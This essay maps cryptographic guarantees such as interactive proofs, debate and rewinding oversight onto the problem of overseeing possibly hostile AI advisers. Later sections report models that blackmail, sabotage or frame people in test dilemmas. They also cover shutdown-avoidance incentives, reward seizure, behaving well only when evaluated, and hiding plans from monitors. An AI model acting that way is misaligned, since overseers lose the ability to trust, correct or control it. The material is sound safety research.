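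Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a guarantee of this kind for an idealised learner. It watches a human demonstrator and keeps a list of models of how that person chooses actions, each with a probability of being right. Before each action it does the following:

1. It selects the more probable models. A parameter α controls how many it takes seriously.
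2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one model predicts that Hugh would recommend candidate A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, while another predicts 0.9 and 0.1. The imitator recommends each candidate with the lower of its two predicted probabilities, 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B, and asks Hugh with the remaining probability of 0.2. As long as the correct model is among those it uses, the imitator is never more likely than Hugh to choose a given action without asking him, so it will never invent a reference if Hugh never would.

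The main theorem extends this from single actions to whole sequences of events. If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the theorem puts an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour matches one of the models on a known, possibly infinite list, which could include every program that runs in time proportional to the length of its input. It makes no assumption about the environment, and the imitator doesn't need to practise in one that resets after each mistake.

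The imitator also asks for help less often over time. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of the agent's choices. A client would quit if they saw strong evidence that the choices didn't match their tastes. No client quit in 20 runs of roughly 12,000 requests each, and the imitator consulted the agent an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of requests.

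This resembles a one-sided simulation guarantee, with a human in place of the functionality. Any event that is unlikely in the ideal world has limited probability in the real one. But the theorem applies only to a machine that runs a particular learning procedure, so it doesn't cover a model that merely looks like an imitator in tests.

An imitation also keeps the person's faults. If Hugh prefers candidates from his old university, a perfect copy will too, and comparing the two will not reveal this as an error. The ideal is uninformative in situations no human has faced. Nobody has seen how an ordinary person would behave with complete power over everyone else, so copying human behaviour may not make an AI safe in that position.

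Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitation learners probably wouldn't cause human extinction, and respond to six arguments that they might, including the argument from deceptive alignment. They say most of the six are stories about a subroutine inside the imitator. That dispute is about whether training would really produce an imitator, whereas the simulation definition would take successful imitation as its standard.

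### The limit at human ability

Even a perfect imitation of Hugh can't give better answers than Hugh would. If the environment sends a question that Hugh would get wrong, a correct answer distinguishes the imitator from him. Similarly, according to Arbital, a program that predicts what a helpful human would do, and then does it, is never more useful than a simulation of that human.

In practice it may be less useful. Imperfect predictions can make its behaviour much worse than the person's, and predicting someone accurately is a superhuman skill. If Alice tries to do whatever she thinks Bob would do, she may do worse than if she used her own judgement, even if Bob is brilliant.

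A copy could still be valuable. If the definition ignores speed and cost, a company could run a thousand imitations of Hugh at once, each answering in seconds what takes him an hour. But each answer would be no better than Hugh's. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a 2020 paper on a cautious kind of AI agent, tentatively suggests that people "very often" fail to notice patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have seen. An agent that used those patterns could outperform its human mentor, so it wouldn't be an imitation.

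Developers already train language models to do more than imitate human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes leading language models as trained to earn rewards while staying close to a base model that only predicts text. Training penalises the system more the further its probabilities move from the base model's. The aim is a system that improves on human text but does nothing a trusted person wouldn't do.

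This restraint can fail because the base model is uncertain about people. If a trusted person would never take some action, the penalty for taking it would be infinite. But a base model that can't rule the action out might give it a probability of one in a thousand. The penalty for always taking it would then be only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), which a large enough reward could outweigh. The 2024 version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes the resulting rule as avoiding what you know I would never do. Using the cautious imitator as the base model gives a stricter rule of avoiding anything I might never do. The stricter rule is safer, but it sometimes requires the system to refuse to act at all, and it becomes more restrictive as the system's plans become less familiar.

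### A loyal AI would have the same problem

These difficulties don't depend on the AI being hostile. In the steering problem, the black boxes work exactly as described. Christiano argues that the problem would remain even with unlimited computing power, because people can't say exactly what it means to be as useful as possible. He lists specifying a goal and building an agent that reliably pursues it as separate problems.

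A perfectly loyal hiring adviser would face the same question. It would want to recommend the better candidate, but the company might not have decided whether "better" means more productive next year, easier to work with, or more likely to stay. Asking the company would help, but it might not know, or its managers might give different answers.

The reverse is also true. A component can be hostile even when everyone agrees on what it should do:

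| | Someone can write the functionality | Nobody can write the functionality |
|---|---|---|
| The component runs honest code | Ordinary encryption; the sealed-bid auction | A loyal adviser; the steering problem |
| The component may be hostile | Subverted encryption; untrusted quantum devices | An adviser that may be hostile |

The specification problem is therefore independent of the role reversal, and progress on one need not help with the other. Watchdogs and reverse firewalls deal with hostile code, but they require a written specification. A complete specification of good advice would give auditors something to check against, but it wouldn't make a hostile adviser follow it.

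The two problems make each other worse. Suppose a company's written rule for choosing between candidates gives a bad answer for one applicant in a thousand, perhaps because it trusts references that a few people forge. A loyal adviser would occasionally meet such an applicant and might warn the company. A hostile adviser asked to pick one person from 10,000 applicants would have about ten such applicants available, and could recommend one while following the rule exactly.

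## Can a weaker judge hold a stronger component to a definition?

To catch an adviser that picks one of the ten applicants its rule misjudges, someone has to search the files about as well as the adviser did. Universal composability assumes this ability by allowing the adversary and the environment, which tries to tell the real world from the ideal one, to be any efficient programs. But people who judge an AI may read far more slowly than it does and understand less of what they read.

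### What "cannot be told apart" is worth

Two systems that look identical to a weak tester may be very different. Suppose an ideal adviser always recommends the better of two candidates, which is A in half of all cases, and another adviser tosses a coin. A tester who sees only the recommendations finds that both advisers name A half the time, so the tester's advantage in telling the advisers apart is zero. A tester who can also rate the candidates sees that the ideal adviser is always right and the coin-tosser is right only half the time, which gives an advantage of 0.5.

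Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use a definition that makes the tester's strength explicit. It starts from a family of tests. Each test reads a question, an answer and the probabilities an imitator gave to the possible answers, and outputs a number from −1 to 1. The imitator is indistinguishable from the truth, relative to that family, if for every test f in it:

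**| average of f on true answers − average of f on the imitator's answers | < δ.**

The smaller the family, the more imitators pass. If no test in it looks at the candidates' files, the coin-tosser passes for any δ.

A small family of tests also weakens the composition theorem, because the theorem's proof runs the rest of the system inside the environment. If the definition allows only tests that a person could carry out in an hour, the theorem covers only surroundings that a person could simulate in an hour. That excludes a company network full of other AI systems.

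Cryptographers don't need an actual strong tester, because a proof covers every efficient environment, including ones far more capable than whoever wrote the proof. Nobody has such a proof for a trained adviser, so people have to test it themselves, and their abilities limit the guarantee. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

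A filter of that kind works alone. A weak judge can do much better by making the stronger party answer questions.

### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover, which may have unlimited computing power, and a verifier, which must run in polynomial time and has no reason to trust the prover. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) credits the definition to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and a similar one to Babai.

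For example, suppose Alice is colour-blind, and Bob claims that two balls which look the same to her have different colours. They can settle the matter as follows:

1. Alice shows Bob one ball, then hides both behind her back.
2. She tosses a coin to decide whether to show him the same ball again or the other one.
3. Bob says whether it is the same ball.

If the colours differ, Bob is always right. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of being right in all twenty rounds is 1 in 1,048,576. If he is right every time, Alice can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

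Write L for the set of true statements of some kind and V for the verifier. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, state the two requirements like this:

- **Completeness:** for every x in L, there is an honest prover that makes V accept with probability 1.
- **Soundness:** for every x outside L and every prover P*, V accepts with probability at most δ.

"Every prover" includes provers that can do in a second what V couldn't do in a century. Soundness therefore holds even against an adversary stronger than the judge, a guarantee that universal composability doesn't require. Some protocols are sound only against efficient provers, and cryptographers call these arguments rather than proofs.

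### Trust that changes sides

Zero-knowledge proofs also guarantee the prover that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The simulation definition of this guarantee requires that, for every efficient verifier V*, there is an efficient simulator that can, without the prover's help, produce a convincing imitation of everything V* sees.

Alice can easily simulate her conversation with Bob, because she knows whether she switched the balls and could write down his correct replies herself. But this only works if she follows the rules. If she shows Bob a third ball in step 2, his answer tells her whether it matches the first, which she couldn't have worked out alone. The protocol would need a further safeguard to be fully zero-knowledge.

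The three guarantees make different assumptions about the same two parties:

| Guarantee | Prover | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness: V accepts true statements | Honest | Honest |
| Soundness: V rarely accepts false ones | Any program at all | Honest |
| Zero knowledge: V learns nothing more | Honest | Any efficient program |

Cryptographers thus already reverse the roles within a single definition. They trust the prover to protect its own secret, since no protocol can help a prover that publishes it, but they don't trust it about whether the statement is true. Proofs of inference that hide a model's weights work the same way. A definition can therefore describe a component without requiring that it be trusted for everything.

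### Checking a product without multiplying

Freivalds' check shows that verifying an answer can take much less computation than producing it. A prover claims that the product of two n-by-n tables of numbers, A and B, is C. The verifier picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if they are equal.

Take a small case:

**A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], claimed C = [19 22; 43 51].**

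The last entry should be 50. With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the verifier rejects. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the verifier misses the error. Of the four possible lists, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

One list misses an error with probability at most 1/2, whatever the size of the tables. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. If the other numbers in r stay fixed, changing the number in position j from 0 to 1 changes entry i of (AB − C)r by that nonzero amount. Entry i can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two choices exposes the error. Twenty independent lists all miss it with probability at most 2^(−20), which is less than one in a million.

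For n = 10,000, multiplying A and B by the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications. Checking C with one list takes at most 300 million, so all twenty lists take at most 6 billion, less than 1% as many. But the verifier must pick the lists after the prover commits to C, because a prover that knew them could choose errors that none of the lists would reveal. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) develops interactive checks for other problems of this kind.

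The theory applies to much more than tables of numbers. A polynomial-time verifier can check any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that this theorem becomes false when the computation can consult a black box. Human judgement is such a black box, because nobody can write it out as a formula for the verifier to manipulate.

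### Two provers in front of a judge

Debate avoids this obstacle by adding a second prover. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI models to argue for opposite answers while a human decides who wins. They proved that with perfect play, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and this result still holds with the black box. Their only experiment was a basic one on images of handwritten digits. They also warned that training might be unsafe even if the debaters it would eventually produce were aligned.

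A judge needs to read very little of a debate. Suppose two debaters disagree about the output of a circuit with about a million (2^20) logic gates. One writes down the value at every gate, and the other points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's 20-bit location, its disputed value and the two input values, which is 23 bits in all. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge can decide every problem that debate can efficiently decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

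Real models have limited computing power, so the 2023 work restricts the honest debater to polynomial time, while the dishonest one may still have unlimited power. If a computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and the judge consults a human only a constant number of times. The theorem assumes that the judge can question separate copies of each debater that don't communicate, that the honest debater can predict human judgements accurately, and that a person with enough time could have checked the whole written argument.

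People don't always answer the same question the same way, so another theorem allows random answers. It requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final result shifts by less than Kε. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument.

For example, suppose the models review the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would call it clearly flawed. If the other debater objects, raters look at only that study, and the first debater wins if roughly three quarters of them agree that it is clearly flawed.

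The constant is large. With K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million human answers on the one disputed step. A version that the researchers checked with the proof assistant Lean uses different constants, but the theorem is better evidence of how the number of answers grows than of how many a debate would need.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate can still fail if a dishonest debater hides a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater then splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. One of these claims is false, but finding out which one requires factoring the number, which neither debater can do. This is called the obfuscated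 arguments problem, and it has also arisen in experiments with human debaters.

The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, doesn't require anyone to find the flaw:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether its probability is too high or too low. It then splits that subclaim in turn.
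4. In the last round, human judgement settles a simple claim.

The prover earns more for correctly predicting the direction of a larger error. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know which range is the exception, so it will probably pick one where the 90% estimate is only 10 points too low. If it splits that range in the same way, the next error will be about one point, so hiding the flaw earns the prover almost nothing.

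The estimator's probabilities may be far from the truth on any one subclaim, as long as the prover can't distinguish them from the truth. The family of tests in the definition therefore consists of those the prover could run. The prover, which is the stronger party, does the distinguishing, and the human judge only has to settle the last claim.

The theorem calls an argument ρ-stable if errors of probability at most ε in each subclaim can change its conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of studies favour a drug and the conclusion is that most do, ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps, all of them essential, has a ρ of 100. For a debate of depth d, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

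- **Completeness:** an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and argue stably earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. This may fail on a small fraction of questions.
- **Soundness:** for every prover, some estimator keeps its average payoff below p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly, and a smaller η requires a larger estimator.

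Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If every available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects even the correct ones. A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

The theorem does not by itself provide a working judge. The bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which exceeds a billion when q is 10. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the judge can be wrong about a particular one. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it uses the true answers to build one, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.

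### One prover and no ally

Debate works only if one of the two models plays honestly, so a judge who trusts neither can't rely on it. Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover. They cite a proof that this can't work efficiently for every computation that queries a black box, because some outputs depend on every one of the black box's answers being right, and the verifier would have to check them all.

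Robust computations avoid the problem. Suppose an adviser summarises 10,000 human judgements, and the result stays the same unless more than 5% of them change. To support a false result, the adviser must misreport more than 500 of them. A verifier who checks 270 at random has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing every misreported one.

The adviser must settle on its 10,000 reports before it learns which ones the verifier will check. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols uses a cryptographic commitment for this, so its soundness holds only against efficient provers. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, instead use the fact that the verifier may control the computer on which the model runs:

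1. The model works out its full list of reports but doesn't send it.
2. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model and asks for one entry.
3. It restores the snapshot and asks for another, as many times as it likes.

Rewinding the model between questions leaves it no record of earlier ones, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. Cryptographers had long used two provers for a similar purpose. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes how the inventors of that method compared it to questioning suspects who are trying to cover up a crime. Rewinding allows one model to take the place of the separate provers.

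For robust computations, this gives soundness without cryptography, even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues count the absence of cryptography as an advantage, partly because recent results found by AI cast doubt on some cryptographic assumptions. In their experiment, a small image classifier stood in for human judgement. The verifier consulted it a median of about 76 times, with a soundness error of 2^(−40), for computations that would otherwise have needed up to 67 million consultations. Checking was faster than recomputing only when recomputing would have needed more than about seven million consultations.

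The guarantee fails if the prover can write to any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind, such as a remote server. The model would then have the kind of lasting memory that makes reused quantum devices unsafe.

A single prover can also help auditors check a claim about a whole model, such as "95% of its answers are harmless". In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) let the model's owner do most of the scoring while the auditor checks a small part. An auditor working alone needs about 1/g² evaluations to distinguish two rates that differ by g. With the owner's help, the auditor needs only about 1/g, even though the owner may lie. For a difference of one percentage point, that is about 100 evaluations instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

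The protocols also allow the owner and auditor to disagree about what counts as harmless. If the two score 2% of outputs in opposite ways and agree on the rest, the gap must exceed four percentage points. Interaction can't make the claim more precise than their agreement about what "harmless" means.

### Models that prove their own answers

Knowing a model's average accuracy does little to help a user judge a particular answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to give an answer and then convince a verifier that it is right. Someone first fixes a function that gives the correct answer to each question, and writes a verifier with a proven soundness error s. A model is β-self-proving if, on questions from a given distribution, the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β.

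If β is 95% and s is 1%, at least 94% of the model's answers are correct. More importantly, the verifier accepts any particular wrong answer with probability at most 1%, regardless of who wrote the question or what produced the answer. Soundness therefore still holds in every case, but completeness is now an average because a trained model will sometimes fail to prove a correct answer.

Amit and colleagues prove that one of their training methods works if the training objective has a convenient shape and suitable parameters exist, among other conditions. Real neural networks may not meet these conditions. But the user doesn't depend on that theorem, because the verifier rarely accepts a false answer, even if training fails or produces a model that tries to deceive it.

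All of this depends on the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that work of this kind uses hand-crafted verifiers, and studies trained ones instead. A trained verifier could handle questions for which nobody can write a checking program, but someone would need to prove that no prover can fool it, which is the original difficulty.

A human verifier makes mistakes, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. Suppose a clerk performs Freivalds' check and overlooks a mismatch one time in ten, at random. The clerk then misses an error with probability at most 0.55 on each list, and misses it on all twenty lists at most about once in 156,000 attempts. A few more lists would bring this below one in a million. If the clerk instead never looks at the last row, a prover who knows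 this can put the error there, and the clerk will miss it however many lists are used.

### Claims and choices

Soundness protects a judge from false claims, however much stronger the prover is. The hiring adviser could prove that candidate B scored higher on a published test, or that a calculation of B's sales figures is correct. The adviser can't yet prove that B is the better person to hire, because nobody has written down what would make that true.

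Debate seems to use human judgement in place of the missing specification. In the theorems, the correct answer is then whatever those judgements imply. The protocol therefore works as intended even if the raters consistently undervalue quiet candidates and an honest debater wins by predicting that they will.

An adviser can also mislead with claims that are all true. It might prove that A missed three deadlines and that B speaks four languages, but leave out that B's last employer fired B for fraud. A second debater could prove the firing. The user would then have to weigh the fraud against the missed deadlines, and no verifier can check that decision until someone has said what the right answer would be.

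## Is a trained model an adversary in the cryptographer's sense?

Soundness holds against every possible prover, but a company that wants hiring advice deals with only one, the model it has chosen. The model's developers picked its training data and training method, so they know something about how it is likely to behave. Cryptographers assume no such knowledge of an attacker. Alignment researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge developers have.

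### "Every adversary" and one program

When a definition covers every efficient adversary, nobody has to guess what the attacker will do. This caution has little downside if some protocol meets the definition. Even if the real Bob would never have thought of cheating in the sealed-bid auction, a commitment scheme that stops every efficient Bob only takes Alice's computer slightly longer. The protection also lasts as attackers get cleverer. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* cites an argument by Christine Peterson and co-authors that a system's formal security doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence, so it could hold against advanced AI.

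Arbital's *AI safety mindset* explains why such protection is harder to achieve than ordinary reliability. An engineer has to find one bridge design that stands up, whereas a cryptographer's design has to withstand every attack an opponent can think of. Surviving all the attacks so far doesn't prove that it will survive the next.

No design for using advice works with every possible adviser. Suppose the company can't judge candidates itself, and A and B are equally likely to be the better one. One possible adviser always names the better candidate, and another always names the worse. If the company follows the advice with probability p, it hires the better candidate with probability p under the first adviser and 1 − p under the second. The smaller of these is at most ½, which the company could get by tossing a coin, so a guarantee that covers both advisers gives it no reason to consult either.

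Suppose training produces the second adviser with probability δ and the first otherwise. A company that always follows the advice then hires the better candidate with probability 1 − δ. If δ is 1%, this probability is 99% instead of 50%, and the whole improvement comes from the assumption about training.

This 1% is a probability over training runs. If ten thousand companies use the same model, there is a 1% chance that all of them get bad advice, which is very different from 1% of them getting it. The figure is also hard to establish by trial, because a developer would have to train 299 models independently and find nothing wrong with any of them to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs go wrong. This assumes that the developer would recognise a bad model.

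### The non-adversarial principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, holds that developers should never end up in a contest with their own AI. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, a developer who doesn't want an AI to use the internet should first ask how to build one that wouldn't try. Disconnecting it is still sensible, but only as a fallback. Nuclear engineers similarly put a concrete shell around a reactor without planning for the core to melt.

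The argument treats an AI as a search for plans that achieve some goal. A developer who relies on keeping the AI disconnected is running a search for ways onto the internet and hoping it finds none. To be confident that it won't find any, the developer would have to anticipate every kind of plan. Arbital suggests that a disconnected computer might send mobile phone signals by timing its memory accesses, and adds that any plan people can write down is one they have already thought of. On this argument, running the search is foolish even if it finds nothing.

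The non-adversarial principle allows treating the AI as a corrupted party as a fallback in this sense, but it changes what a blocked attack means. Catching a party that cheats counts as a success in Aumann and Lindell's protocols for covert adversaries, whereas the principle holds that a developer who catches an AI trying to escape should be astonished and should find out which assumption was wrong.

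Nobody knows how to follow the principle reliably. A robot that wants to fetch coffee can't do so once someone switches it off, so a general search for ways to get coffee will also turn up ways to stay on. Arbital describes what happens when designers try to patch this:

- If the AI values having an off-switch, it still wants nobody to press it.
- If it wants people to press the switch whenever they choose to, it has a reason to influence their choice.
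- If it wants to shut down once someone presses the switch, it may first build another agent to fetch the coffee.

### Whether security is the right comparison

Some alignment researchers share Yudkowsky's aim but think that comparing alignment with computer security makes alignment look harder than it is. They argue that a filter that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, doesn't adapt to defences in this way, so a training method that produces a well-behaved model 99% of the time should go on doing so. They accept that users will attack a model with hostile inputs, and that a misaligned model, once it exists, would be an adversary.

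One reply is that a powerful search can find a flaw without ill will. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, takes whatever actions bring it the most reward. Marcus Hutter, who devised it, imagined that its creators would train it to do what they wanted by controlling the reward. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the reward signal. Arbital notes that AIXI would then be doing exactly what it is defined to do, not malfunctioning.

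The hiring rule that trusts forged references has the same weakness. If forged references score higher than genuine ones, an adviser that sincerely looks for the highest score will always choose a forger, even if only one applicant in a thousand is one.

Developers can also create this kind of pressure. Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 90 would produce a good model, nine a model that misbehaves in tests, and one a model that misbehaves only in real use. A developer who discards the models that fail and starts again will end up with a model of the last kind about 1.1% of the time. If the developer instead keeps training the nine until they pass, and three of them learn to behave well only in tests, that figure rises to 4%, even though gradient descent never adapted to anyone's defences.

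*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* points out that an AI product may itself become the attacker. Unlike a badly built bridge, which falls down, a badly built AI might look for weaknesses in its safeguards and hide them until it could use them. A comment on the essay replies that developers face no strong adversary while they are still trying to prevent one from arising. But a chance failure could create one and would then be hard to correct, so developers need very low failure rates, which in the hiring example means a tiny δ. The comment assumes that AI will improve gradually, and its writer would be much less optimistic about a sudden jump.

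*Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes Paul Christiano's claim that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", and its converse. One reason is that an AI's code, hardware and rewards have to withstand attackers anyway. Another is that an attacker will probably engineer any serious failure before it arises naturally. This is a good argument for testing models with hostile inputs and poisoned data, but it is less useful for failures that only a model more capable than any human attacker could cause.

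All sides agree that if a finished model works against its developers, something went wrong earlier, but they disagree about how likely that is. Pessimists think that few combinations of training data and objective produce an aligned AI, so developers should examine those choices as suspiciously as cryptographers examine a new cipher. Their critics think alignment is much easier to achieve. The two sides disagree partly about how far the effects of training extend beyond the training cases, which experiments can measure.

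### How far alignment training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained it further on various datasets.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
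|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset contained about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very like the test, but it helped only a little. Examples that included the AI's reasons worked much better. In the advice dataset, the user has to make the difficult choice and the AI only discusses it. That dataset matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

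The narrower training, on dilemmas like those in the test, improved the score on that test but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* describes a similar effect in a prison, where guards who watch one office may only lead the prisoners to dig their tunnel from another.

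Training on documents instead of conversations also had a large effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

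These results suggest that developers can influence a model's behaviour well beyond the cases they train on, but they don't yet show that developers can predict the effect. Before using the advice dataset, the researchers had Claude rewrite every answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less encouraging summary from inside the same company. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in the July 2026 exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)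 attributes that incident and three others partly to poor operational security, and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found little lasting benefit from training a model on documents in which AIs behave well. It compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One version was trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs behave well, another on the same number in which AIs behave badly, and the third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked as expected. In most tests based on ordinary conversations, the good and bad documents led to similar behaviour, and across the tests of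 agents the three versions showed no significant difference on average. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs.

The contrast may be due to differences in the documents or in the later training. Kutasov and colleagues followed the documents with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's later training rewarded correct answers. The effect of a dataset may therefore depend on the training before and after it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this in two models that ended up with different values after identical alignment training, because they had earlier been trained on documents about different specifications of good behaviour.

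Developers have growing evidence that they can fix failures they have already identified. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents devised training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks could already measure these failures, and such benchmarks might miss a hidden second behaviour.

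Researchers who think well of current models can still doubt that progress will continue. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, now ARC's executive director, puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. Even if the methods could work in principle, developers might not apply them well enough.

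### Restricting the adversary

A definition that guarantees good advice can't cover every adviser, so it has to cover a smaller class of programs, C. The guarantee then depends on two claims. A theorem must show that the safeguards work against every program in C, except with probability ε. Evidence about training must show that the model falls outside C with probability at most δ. Together these give

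**probability of failure ≤ δ + ε.**

Applying this formula to AI is an interpretation, but Tan and Nahar's bound for certified quantum devices combines errors in the same way. If ε is 2^(−40) and δ is 1%, almost all the risk comes from δ, which better cryptography can't reduce.

Choosing C involves a trade-off. If C contains every efficient program, δ is zero but the theorem is false. If C contains only good advisers, the theorem is trivial, but showing that δ is small amounts to solving alignment. A useful restriction would be somewhere in between, and the evidence for it would have to look different if the restriction were false.

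The easiest restriction to support is a limit on how often the model misbehaves in cases that developers can test, much like the limit in the backdoor-defence game. *Teaching Claude Why* provides evidence of this kind. But *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes safe inputs from "dangerous inputs", which are situations where an AI that went rogue could succeed. A model can have a low average failure rate and still fail on every dangerous input. If ten of a model's million daily requests are dangerous inputs, and it misbehaves on those ten and no others, its failure rate is one in 100,000. Developers can't safely test the model on dangerous inputs, and it may recognise safe imitations.

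A restriction on the model's goals might help more. According to *Returning to ARC*, current AI systems are obsessively focused on their immediate task and would take over only if that helped them complete it. Anthropic's explanation of the 2026 incidents fits this description. If C contained only such programs, an adviser would have no reason to save one client's secrets for a later job, or to make every company hire badly on the same day. Safeguards could then concentrate on what the model might do to complete its current task, which would still include cheating.

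But the evidence for short-term goals could be misleading. Christiano warns that training might cause a capable model to drift towards ambitious long-term goals. If those goals led it to seek wide deployment, it would behave well whenever it recognised an evaluation, and training would reward the drift. Developers would then see better behaviour just as the restriction to short-term goals stopped holding.

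Developers could instead restrict how much planning a model can do without writing it down. They can measure this ability by giving the model difficult problems and forbidding written reasoning. If deceiving its users took more planning than the model could do silently, some of the plan would appear in text that a monitor could read. The monitor would still need to recognise a disguised plan. The restriction is also getting weaker as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

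The narrowest class contains only the model that developers have trained. They know every weight, and a certificate of training could establish which data and updates produced the weights, but they can't work out from this how the model will behave in a new situation. In Christiano's example, researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves some type of mathematics problem by running it, but they can't predict the rate by analysing the network. So when researchers apply cryptographic definitions to a trained model, "every program" partly stands in for what developers don't know about a program they already have.

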